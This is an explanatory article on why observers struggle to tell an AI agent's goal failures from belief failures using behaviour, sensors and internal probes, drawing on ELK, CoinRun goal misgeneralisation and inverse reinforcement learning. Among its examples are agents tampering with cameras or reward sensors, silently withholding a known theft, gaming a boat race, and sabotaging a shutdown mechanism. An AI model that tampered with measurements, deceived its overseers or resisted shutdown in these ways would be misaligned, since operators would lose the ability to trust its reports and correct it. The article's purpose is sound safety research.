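# Limits of external measurement for detecting an agent's internal goal failures

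## What an observer can measure and what a goal failure is

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its designers give it a goal, mostly by rewarding some behaviour during training, and later want to check that it is pursuing that goal. They cannot read the goal directly, because most current agents are neural networks, whose billions of learned numbers include no explicit statement of an objective. Instead, they infer the goal from the agent's actions, its written output, readings from the sensors around it and, increasingly, measurements of activity inside the network. This inference can be wrong because an agent with the wrong goal can produce the same measurements as an agent with the right one.

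The standard example is a diamond in a vault. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building full of sensors and actuators which an AI system operates to keep thieves away from the diamond. The owner watches through a camera. Inside the system, a learned predictor takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A second model, which has learned from human ratings, scores the predicted pictures, and a search procedure picks the sequence with the best score. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner goes by the picture, and the picture shows the diamond on its pedestal. At least four situations could lie behind it:

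- The agent kept the thieves out, and the diamond is there.
- The camera froze on an old frame before a thief came in. The agent relies on the same camera and takes the diamond to be safe.
- The agent altered the camera, say by fixing a photograph in front of the lens, and the diamond is gone.
- A thief swapped the diamond for a glass copy. The agent's model of the room registers the swap, and the agent says nothing.

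The diamond's presence is a latent variable for the owner, meaning a fact about the world that the owner cannot observe directly. Whether a fact is latent depends on the observer and the instruments available. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of Neptune in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846.

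Altering the camera is measurement tampering, which means making measurements show success when the outcome they stand for did not occur. This can happen without malice, because the search ranks plans by their predicted pictures, and a plan that covers the lens can rank as high as one that stops the thief. To predict what the camera would show, the predictor must somehow represent the covered lens. Christiano and colleagues write that the model "knows" about the tampering in this sense. They use the term eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the problem of training a system to report such things honestly.

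### Beliefs, objective and choice

To say what went wrong in each situation, it helps to split the agent into parts. It has beliefs about the world, an objective that ranks outcomes, and a rule for choosing an action in the light of both. Decision theory writes the ideal version compactly: after an observation *o*, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(*w* | *o*) · U(*w*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the ways *w* the world might be, P gives the agent's degree of belief in each, and U gives the value of doing *a* in that world. Real agents follow the formula loosely at best. Something inside them still has to turn the considerations for and against each option into a choice, and that process is the agent's internal weighing.

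A belief failure is a fault in P. The agent pursues the intended objective but acts wrongly because it is mistaken about the world, as the vault agent does when the camera freezes. Friedl and colleagues distinguish mistakes caused by bad information from mistakes caused by a bad model of the world, using the example of a football referee who must call offside from the linesmen's reports. In the first case, the referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, but this time they are wrong, and nobody in his position could have done better. In the second, the referee is convinced that his linesmen take bribes, so he discounts their reports, which happen to be perfect, and gets the call wrong.

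In a goal failure, the fault is in U, and the agent competently pursues an objective other than the one its designers intended. The agent that covers the lens, for example, is pursuing a good picture. In a capability failure, P and U are both in order, but the agent still fails, as when it sees the thief and has the right objective but locks the wrong door. An observer of the vault would usually then see an empty pedestal, so this failure belongs on the list above only if the thief leaves a copy behind.

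The silent agent is harder to classify. It may be engaged in strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another party to bring about some outcome. Or it may be silent because nobody asked and training never rewarded volunteering bad news. Smith and colleagues argue that telling strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals, and that for current language models the facts may not determine which claims are right.

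Distinguishing goal failures from belief failures matters because the remedies differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy document from Google DeepMind, separates mistakes, where a system does harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. Its example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The paper recommends ordinary safety engineering for mistakes, such as testing, more capable systems and staged deployment. For misalignment, it recommends treating the system as a possible insider threat, by monitoring it and restricting its access. An operator who mistakes a goal failure for a belief failure will give the agent better sensors, which will also give it a more accurate picture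 of the obstacles to its goal.

Repeating a task can separate some of the cases. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed model each task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into a consistent part and an inconsistent part (error = bias² + variance). They tested frontier models from 2025. For every model and task, a larger share of the error was inconsistent when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. They interpret consistent error as a sign of a wrong goal and inconsistent error as a sign of incoherence. Inconsistent error is fairly good evidence of incoherence, but consistent error is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than it seems, because a stable false belief also produces the same error every time. The agent with the frozen camera, for example, would be wrong in all 30 runs.

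### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known goal failure in a real system comes from CoinRun, a platform video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on the game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, and in every training level the coin was at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

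Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent that met its objective in training competently pursues a different one in new conditions. The reward is correct throughout, unlike in the vault example, where the designers scored pictures and so asked for the wrong thing. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical reward in training, and the agent learned to go right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

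Counting outcomes alone would have hidden much of this goal failure. In a replication for the paper *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline agent in 55.50%. Coins often lie on the way to the exit, and the small difference could come from the standard agent's learned skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59.13% figure could be mistaken for evidence that the agent wants coins and sometimes misses them.

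Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of a recorded path. In the first, an agent pursuing some objective produced the path, and the path's probability is averaged over a range of possible objectives. In the second, the path came from a device with a fixed set of responses and no objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low in the new conditions and the path is more probable under the agent explanation. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralising policy was an agent, and 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered when its starting point moved. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

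Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, a goal failure. It could observe each penalty and would have scored better by standing still. Shah and colleagues define a goal as any task that the behaviour can be seen as solving well, whether or not the agent internally represents or desires it. Several goals can therefore fit the same behaviour.

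Under this definition, goal failure also depends on what somebody intended. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The same network's choice is a goal failure if its designers wanted it to pursue lines, but a success if they wanted it to pursue yellow things.

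Goals in this behavioural sense are fairly orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours, then tested each on 276 pairings of objects that it had not seen in training. They fitted a single score per object for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairings. Agents trained on two goals in turn still showed some preference for features of the first.

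### Four kinds of measurement

An observer of the vault can measure four things. The first is the outcome, as sensors report it. The owner can only infer whether the diamond is safe from a picture, a weight on a scale or a guard's report, and each of these can be wrong or tampered with.

An observer can also log the agent's actions, such as the commands it sends to doors and cameras. The log might contain the command that moved a panel in front of the lens, but somebody would have to recognise it among thousands of others.

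The agent's words include its answers to questions and, for a language model, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. If the agent is honest, which roughly means that it reports what it thinks is most likely, an observer can find out whether the diamond is still there by asking it. Both the agent's words and its actions may also depend on signs that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

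An agent's inputs, outputs and actions are external in the strict sense, and what an observer can learn from them alone is called behavioural or black-box evidence. Most oversight of deployed agents relies on this evidence. Such oversight depends on monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that developers commonly have a second language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. The researchers' tests of frontier models suggest that many of the properties that make such review work are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

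The fourth thing an observer can measure is the agent's internal state, which consists of its weights and its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works). This is called internal or white-box evidence. Activations are only numbers, so researchers have to decode them to learn about the agent's beliefs or goals. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect some property.

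Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that had to cross a grid to reach a goal square. They used probes to decode the map the model seemed to be using from its activations, then checked whether its moves made sense on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. An observer who saw only the moves would see an agent straying from its goal, but one who also had the decoded map would classify many of those moves as belief failures.

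The accuracy of the decoded map depends heavily on the probe. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, one type of probe identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, while a simpler, linear type identified only 39.1%. With errors that frequent, some of the model's apparent false beliefs may be probe errors. When the researchers overwrote activations to test whether the model used the decoded information, its choice of moves changed only if they intervened in all layers at once.

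An observer could also have misread the goal of the CoinRun agents. Each agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, so anyone who inferred the goal from the critic would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

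### The question and the standard of proof

The owner needs to know which of these measurements could tell the four vault situations apart, and how confident to be in the answer. For some pairs of situations and some kinds of measurement, more data of the same kind will not help. A hidden property is identifiable only if each of its possible values would produce different evidence, and goals and beliefs often don't meet that condition when behaviour is the only evidence.

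The confidence an observer needs depends on the claim. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence about misbehaving models by what it allows a researcher to assert. Behavioural evidence can show how often the vault agent covered the lens under particular conditions. Functional evidence can show consequences, for instance that owners who watch the feed reliably fail to notice thefts. Claiming that the agent covered the lens *because* it values the picture over the diamond requires causal-mechanistic evidence, which comes from intervening on the suspected cause and ruling out other explanations.

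Gupta and colleagues find that researchers often use the first kind of evidence to support the last kind of claim. In one of their examples, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. A follow-up investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish the task.

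## Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals and beliefs

Even a perfect log of everything the vault agent ever did would not be enough to determine its goal and beliefs, because each choice depends on both, and different combinations of the two can lead to the same choice. Decision theorists worked on this problem long before it came up for AI, because they hoped to measure people's beliefs from their bets.

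### Beliefs and values multiply

Suppose an agent thinks rain is 20% likely and puts a value of 10 on staying dry if it rains. An umbrella is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to it. Another agent thinks rain is 50% likely but puts a value of only 4 on staying dry. The umbrella is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to this agent too, so both will pay up to 2 for it.

A bet looks like an easy way to separate them. A ticket that pays one coin if it rains should be worth 0.2 to the 20% agent and 0.5 to the 50% agent. But this assumes that a coin is worth as much in the rain as in dry weather. Suppose instead that the 50% agent cares less about everything that happens in the rain, coins included, and more about everything that happens in dry weather:

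| | 20% agent | 50% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying dry in the rain | 10 | 4 |
| Value of a coin in the rain | 1 | 0.4 |
| Value of a coin in dry weather | 1 | 1.6 |

The ticket is now worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the 50% agent too. Paying one coin for an umbrella, whatever the weather, costs it 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1, the same as it costs the 20% agent, so we cannot tell the two agents apart by what they buy or bet on.

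Giving the two agents better information doesn't distinguish them either. Suppose a forecast of rain comes before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, and both agents know this. After hearing the forecast, the 20% agent thinks rain is 50% likely and will pay up to 5 coins for the umbrella. The 50% agent now thinks rain is 80% likely, so the umbrella is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to it. A coin is now worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64 to it, so it will also pay up to 3.2 / 0.64 = 5 coins.

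Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general construction. Let an agent rank acts by Σ p(*s*) · u(*s*, outcome), where p(*s*) is its probability for state *s* of the world and u is the value of the act's outcome in that state. Take any other probabilities q that give every state some chance, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(*s*)/q(*s*). Then

Σ q(*s*) · [p(*s*)/q(*s*)] · u(*s*, outcome) = Σ p(*s*) · u(*s*, outcome),

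because q cancels. Every act keeps its expected utility, so the ranking stays the same. Within the class of probabilities that rule no state out, Baccelli concludes, choices leave the agent's beliefs "fully unidentified".

Suppose an agent guarding a vault seldom checks the back door. It may think thieves rarely come that way, which is a belief failure if they often do. Or it may care little about what they would take, which is a goal failure. Either could produce the same low product of probability and value, so the agent's patrol log is consistent with both.

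Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. It undermines the usual reading of a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage gave axioms under which an agent acts as if it had one utility function and one set of probabilities, but the probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same value in every state. Choices cannot confirm that assumption, because the rescaled agent also obeys all of Savage's axioms.

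Some kinds of state-dependence do show up in an agent's choices. In a letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a Mr Smith whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one version of the case in Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Smith thinks both outcomes equally likely, but he would become cautious as a widower, so that *x* coins would be worth only √*x* to him. He is offered a choice of two bets that each pay 100 coins, one if the operation fails and the other if some 10% event occurs that can only happen if she lives. He picks the 10% event, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of 9 coins he switches to the bet on the operation failing, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The switch violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer would at least notice that Smith's bets are a poor guide to his beliefs,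 whereas the umbrella agents' choices give no such sign.

One remedy is to use preferences about imaginary situations. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplement the agent's actual preferences with those it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. This separates the umbrella agents. If both suppose that rain is 50% likely, the agent that actually believes it is 20% likely would pay 5 coins, and the agent that actually believes it is 50% likely would pay 2. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 axioms don't guarantee a unique answer, because they depend on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, but a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. A later version, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), has the agent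 rank lotteries whose prizes are combinations of a state and an outcome, such as being dry in the rain.

An observer cannot offer an agent rain as a prize, and so has to ask about its preferences for events like rain. Baccelli (2015) argues that every complete solution to this problem must go beyond choices in this way. With an AI agent, that means relying on its answers, but Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about training agents to answer honestly.

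Agents that can influence the events they care about are an exception. If different acts give the states different probabilities, explaining the agent's choices with a false set of beliefs would usually require rescaling the utilities differently for each act, so no single utility function would fit. Baccelli proves in the 2019 paper that choices can then determine the agent's beliefs, provided its acts shift the probabilities in enough independent ways. The vault agent does affect whether thieves get in, so this result may apply to it. But the proof assumes that the agent finds every way of exerting influence equally burdensome, and that the value of an outcome does not depend on the act that led to it.

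### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In the standard setting, the observer and the agent both know how the environment works, so neither has mistaken beliefs about it. The agent is also assumed to act optimally, which leaves only the reward unknown.

Even so, the behaviour usually fits infinitely many rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set. Let R list the reward for each state. Let P_π hold the chances of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and let P_a hold the same chances under action *a*. If γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the future, the long-run value of each state is V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, and the policy is optimal exactly when

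P_π V ≥ P_a V for every action *a*.

The inequalities mean that, from every state, following the policy leads on average to a state at least as good as any other action would. Every reward that satisfies them explains the behaviour perfectly. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Such a heuristic selects one reward but gives no evidence that the agent has that reward.

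*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It could be that only *x* is rewarding, or that a square *y* on the way is mildly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls shows which explanation is right. In one new maze, the agent turns out to prefer *y* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away. The CoinRun researchers ran a similar test when they moved the coin.

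Amin and Singh prove that an observer with complete control over the environment can carry this through to the end. The method has two stages:

- To find the best state, the observer builds an environment in which the agent, placed in one of two states, can either stay there or move to the other. Its choice shows which it prefers. One environment can hold many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.
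- In every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent shows where the state lies between the two extremes.

With *d* states and an allowed error of ε, the number of environments grows only as log(*d*/ε). For 100 states and an error of 0.01, each of the three searches takes about seven environments. The observer still cannot learn the units of the reward or whether the agent gets an extra constant amount, but neither affects what the agent does. The observer also cannot reliably identify an agent that is indifferent to everything, because it may happen to behave like an agent with any other reward.

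The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every environment, however strange, and keep the same reward throughout. It must also behave in these environments as it would anywhere else, which an agent that reacts to signs of a test may not do. The observer must see what the agent would do in every state. Amin and Singh consider complete control over the environment unrealistic, so they also study an observer who can choose only from a fixed set of environments, such as 10-by-10 mazes with movable walls. This observer picks each environment to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. The strategy needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments to come close to the best result that any strategy could guarantee.

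Randomness in an agent's behaviour can make its goals easier to infer. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their choices. How often such an agent picks an action reflects how strongly it prefers that action, whereas an optimal agent without the bonus never reveals the strength of its preferences. An observer can then recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. This works because the observer knows exactly how the agent turns values into choices.

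AI agents are convenient subjects for such experiments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies how to choose environments for learning from a human expert, contrasts the difficulty of observing people with the ease of running an autonomous agent in one more environment. An operator could test an agent in thousands of mazes, but the number of mazes matters less if the agent is not optimal.

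### When the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They had people in mind, whose biases are systematic, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They split an agent into a reward *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's competence and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*), and wants to recover *R*.

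Now define an opposite planner −*p*, which does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative: (−*p*)(R) = *p*(−R). Then

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R).

A strong chess player who wants to win makes exactly the same moves as one who wants to lose but always picks the move that serves that goal worst. Because the two choose the same move in every position, watching more games won't tell them apart. For the same reason, letting Amin and Singh's observer build more environments would not help.

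Many other pairs fit as well. Three of them require no insight into the agent at all:

- a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the agent did and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that avoids the largest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

For any reward, there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy. Without further assumptions, someone acting on the agent's behalf could not rule out a reward under which their regret (how much worse they do than the best policy) is at least half the maximum possible.

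Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not rule out these contrived ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour yields the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three contrived pairs takes only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations available. Flipping both signs also takes only a few lines, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

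These results hold only for reasonable programming languages, in which operations such as negation and picking a maximum are short. Somebody could always design a language whose shortest program outputs the true pair. The claim that the true pair is much more complex than the contrived ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much detail human biases involve. For example, irrelevant numbers have a larger effect on what people will pay for chocolate than on what they will pay for wine, and a true account of the planner would have to specify how much larger. The sign-flip result does not depend on this conjecture.

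People still ascribe goals to each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are plausible, and that observation alone cannot supply these "normative assumptions". The usual interpretation of CoinRun relies on one. An agent that runs past the coin could want to reach the end of the level and be good at getting there, or it could want the coin but have a planner that works only when coins are next to walls. Calling this a goal failure rather than a capability failure assumes that the second explanation is less plausible.

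Knowing how an agent was trained gives developers good reason to accept some of these judgments. Training strengthened whatever earned reward, so it is far-fetched that the agent wants the opposite of its reward and always picks the worst action for getting it. But this evidence comes from the agent's training history rather than its behaviour. It also doesn't settle harder cases, such as whether the agent is trying to get the coin or to go right, because both earned the same reward in training.

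### Predicting an agent in new conditions

To deploy an agent safely, an observer might not need to know everything about it, only what it won't do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much of this an observer can learn under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer knows the agent's utility and has seen the results of every decision in the training environment. The agent is also *grounded* in that environment, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision there. Under these assumptions, the agent has no goal failure and, at least in training, no belief failure.

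After the conditions change, the agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because every model consistent with the training data rates it below some alternative. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and it depends partly on blood pressure, which is also 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer cannot see a patient's type. The operator wants to use the AI on patients who take another drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1. The table gives the outcomes in training and the outcomes with the drug according to two models that the AI might have learned.

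| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Training, treatment 0 | Training, treatment 1 | Model A with drug, treatment 0 | Model A with drug, treatment 1 | Model B with drug, treatment 0 | Model B with drug, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
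| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit the training data exactly, and an AI with either of them would have given treatment 1. With the drug, treatment 1 is still better under model A, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better under model B, by 0.8 to 0.4. The models match for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was 1 anyway, and differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody ever saw with a blood pressure of 1.

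The same split gives the limits of what the observer can know. Patients with a blood pressure of 1 in training make up 40% of the total. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, which contributes 0.4 to its average, and treatment 0 worked for half, which contributes 0.2. The AI could believe anything about the other 60%, so it might put the value of treatment 1 anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and that of treatment 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. In the worst case for treatment 1, its value minus that of treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, the corresponding gap is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the alternative's worst-case gap were above zero. Neither gap is, so the AI is not even weakly predictable.

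Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this calculation. Let *z* be the value that the new conditions impose, and let *c* be whatever the agent knows about the case in front of it. For each decision, the training data supply three numbers: *k* is the share of cases that showed both *c* and *z*, *m* is the average utility in those cases, and *h* is the share of cases that did not show *z* at all. The lowest and highest values that a grounded agent could assign to the decision are then

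lowest = *m* · *k* / (*k* + *h*), highest = (*m* · *k* + *h*) / (*k* + *h*).

The observer can rule out a decision if and only if an alternative's lowest value is higher than that decision's highest value. If the agent knows nothing about the individual case, *k* + *h* equals 1 and the test reduces to the comparison above. If no alternative meets the condition, there are two models that fit all the data but lead to different choices. A larger sample from the same environment won't rule out either model.

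Data from more environments tightens the bounds, as long as the agent is grounded in those environments too. Knowing what has changed also matters a great deal. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure is different, the observer can never rule out any decision, whatever the training data. If the agent and the observer also know how common each blood pressure is among the new patients, the observer can infer something. For an older population in which 90% have a blood pressure of 1, the worst case for treatment 1 is no lower than −0.55, but the bound for treatment 0 stays at −1, which provides no information.

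Bellot and colleagues also ask what behaviour reveals about how an agent sees its own decisions. They define an agent as intending to be fair if, by its own model, a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. The range of values for this difference in outcomes that is compatible with the agent's behaviour always has a width of 1 and includes zero, which would mean the agent intends to be fair. An observer can therefore never prove from behaviour that the agent intends to be unfair, or show that it is close to fair. Harm is somewhat easier to infer. If harming someone means leaving them worse off than a default decision would have, behaviour narrows down how much harm the agent expects to cause.

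The assumptions are generous, and relaxing them weakens the bounds. If the agent's beliefs about the training environment can be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance), the worst-case bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. A more serious relaxation lets the agent pursue a proxy for the utility that the observer measures, as in a goal failure. Suppose that when the measured outcome is good, the proxy is good with probability at least α. For α = 0.9, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. For α = 0, where the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both fall to −1. So the observer needs some prior knowledge of the agent's goal to predict the agent, even if it is only that success in training tended to satisfy that goal.

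### What competence reveals about beliefs

The strongest positive result concerns agents that can pursue many different goals on request. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses its actions accordingly. They assume only that it is competent. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the chance P of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

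√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To extract this estimate, an observer gives the agent either-or goals, which it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Because the agent is competent, its choice is evidence of which way is more likely to work. A series of such choices narrows down the transition probability, much as Amin and Singh's gambles narrow down a reward. The observer needs only the agent's policy. The umbrella problem does not arise, because the observer sets the goals and so knows what counts as success.

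For a transition that happens half the time, a perfect agent that can handle 51 steps guarantees an error of at most 0.1 in the estimated probability. An agent that succeeds half as often must handle 101 steps for the same guarantee. Rare events are harder to estimate because the error can exceed the probability itself. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound for the perfect agent with 51 steps is about 0.006, six times that probability. An agent could therefore do well without having learned how often a rare kind of theft occurs.

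The result holds only for agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which is optimal only for immediate outcomes reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, because the same policy can be optimal whatever those probabilities are. They note that theorems like Savage's typically deal with this case, which helps explain why decision theorists found beliefs so hard to recover from choices.

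The extraction also worked on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. The researchers trained agents on random experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then recovered their world models. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error still shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The environment was very small, and the original proof covers only agents that observe their environment fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with only a partial view, which would include one that watches a vault through a camera.

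This is consistent with the medical example, where full knowledge of the training environment did not determine the AI's model, because the two cases involve different kinds of knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. A medical AI could perfectly predict blood pressure and recovery after each treatment and still have no settled view about what happens when a new drug holds blood pressure at a set level. An agent needs that causal knowledge to adapt to new environments, but not to pursue new goals in the old one.

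The observer mainly recovers the true dynamics of the environment, to which a competent agent's policy must conform. To recover the agent's own beliefs, including its mistaken ones, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the environment. The same procedure then recovers that model. But an observer who adopts this assumption is already assuming that the agent's failures come mostly from false beliefs, and will therefore interpret a goal failure as a false belief.

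An agent's success at assigned goals is also weak evidence of what it would pursue on its own. The theorem requires the agent to achieve the goals it is given, for any reason, so an agent with a hidden objective would meet this requirement as long as it cooperated. The vault's owner could then extract a model that correctly predicts what the camera shows once something covers the lens. This would show that the agent can foresee the effect of covering the lens. To find out whether the agent wants to cover it, the owner would have to infer a reward from the agent's behaviour, and many rewards would fit that behaviour.

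## When the sensors are corrupted

The results so far on inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour assume that the observer sees correctly what the agent did and what came of it. The owner of the vault sees only what the sensors report. What a false report means depends on whose sensor is wrong and why:

| | Accidental fault | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's sensors | A cable fails, and the owner's screen keeps showing an old frame | The agent puts a photograph in front of the owner's camera |
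| Agent's sensors | The agent's only camera freezes, so it misses the thief | A thief plays a recording to the agent's camera |

If only the owner's sensors are wrong, the agent may know where the diamond is, and the owner might be able to find out from the agent. If the agent's sensors are wrong, it has a belief failure and would honestly report that the diamond is safe. If both rely on the same camera, they make the same mistake.

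Accidental sensor faults are usually unrelated to whether the diamond is there and have little to do with faults in other sensors. An agent or a thief, however, has most reason to tamper when the diamond is gone, and to tamper with every sensor that would show this. Engineers can measure how often a camera fails before they install it, but how often an agent tampers depends on what it wants, which the owner is still trying to find out.

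### Rewards that don't match the outcome

A reinforcement learning agent's most important signal is its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how well an agent can do when that signal may be wrong. One example is an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Another is a hypothetical house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. These errors don't average out over many observations as random noise would, because the same situation produces the same false reward every time.

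In their model, each state *s* of the world has a true reward Ṙ(*s*) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(*s*) = C_s(Ṙ(*s*)).

The corruption function C_s may leave the reward unchanged in most states, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent sees only the observed reward R̂, but its regret is calculated from the true reward.

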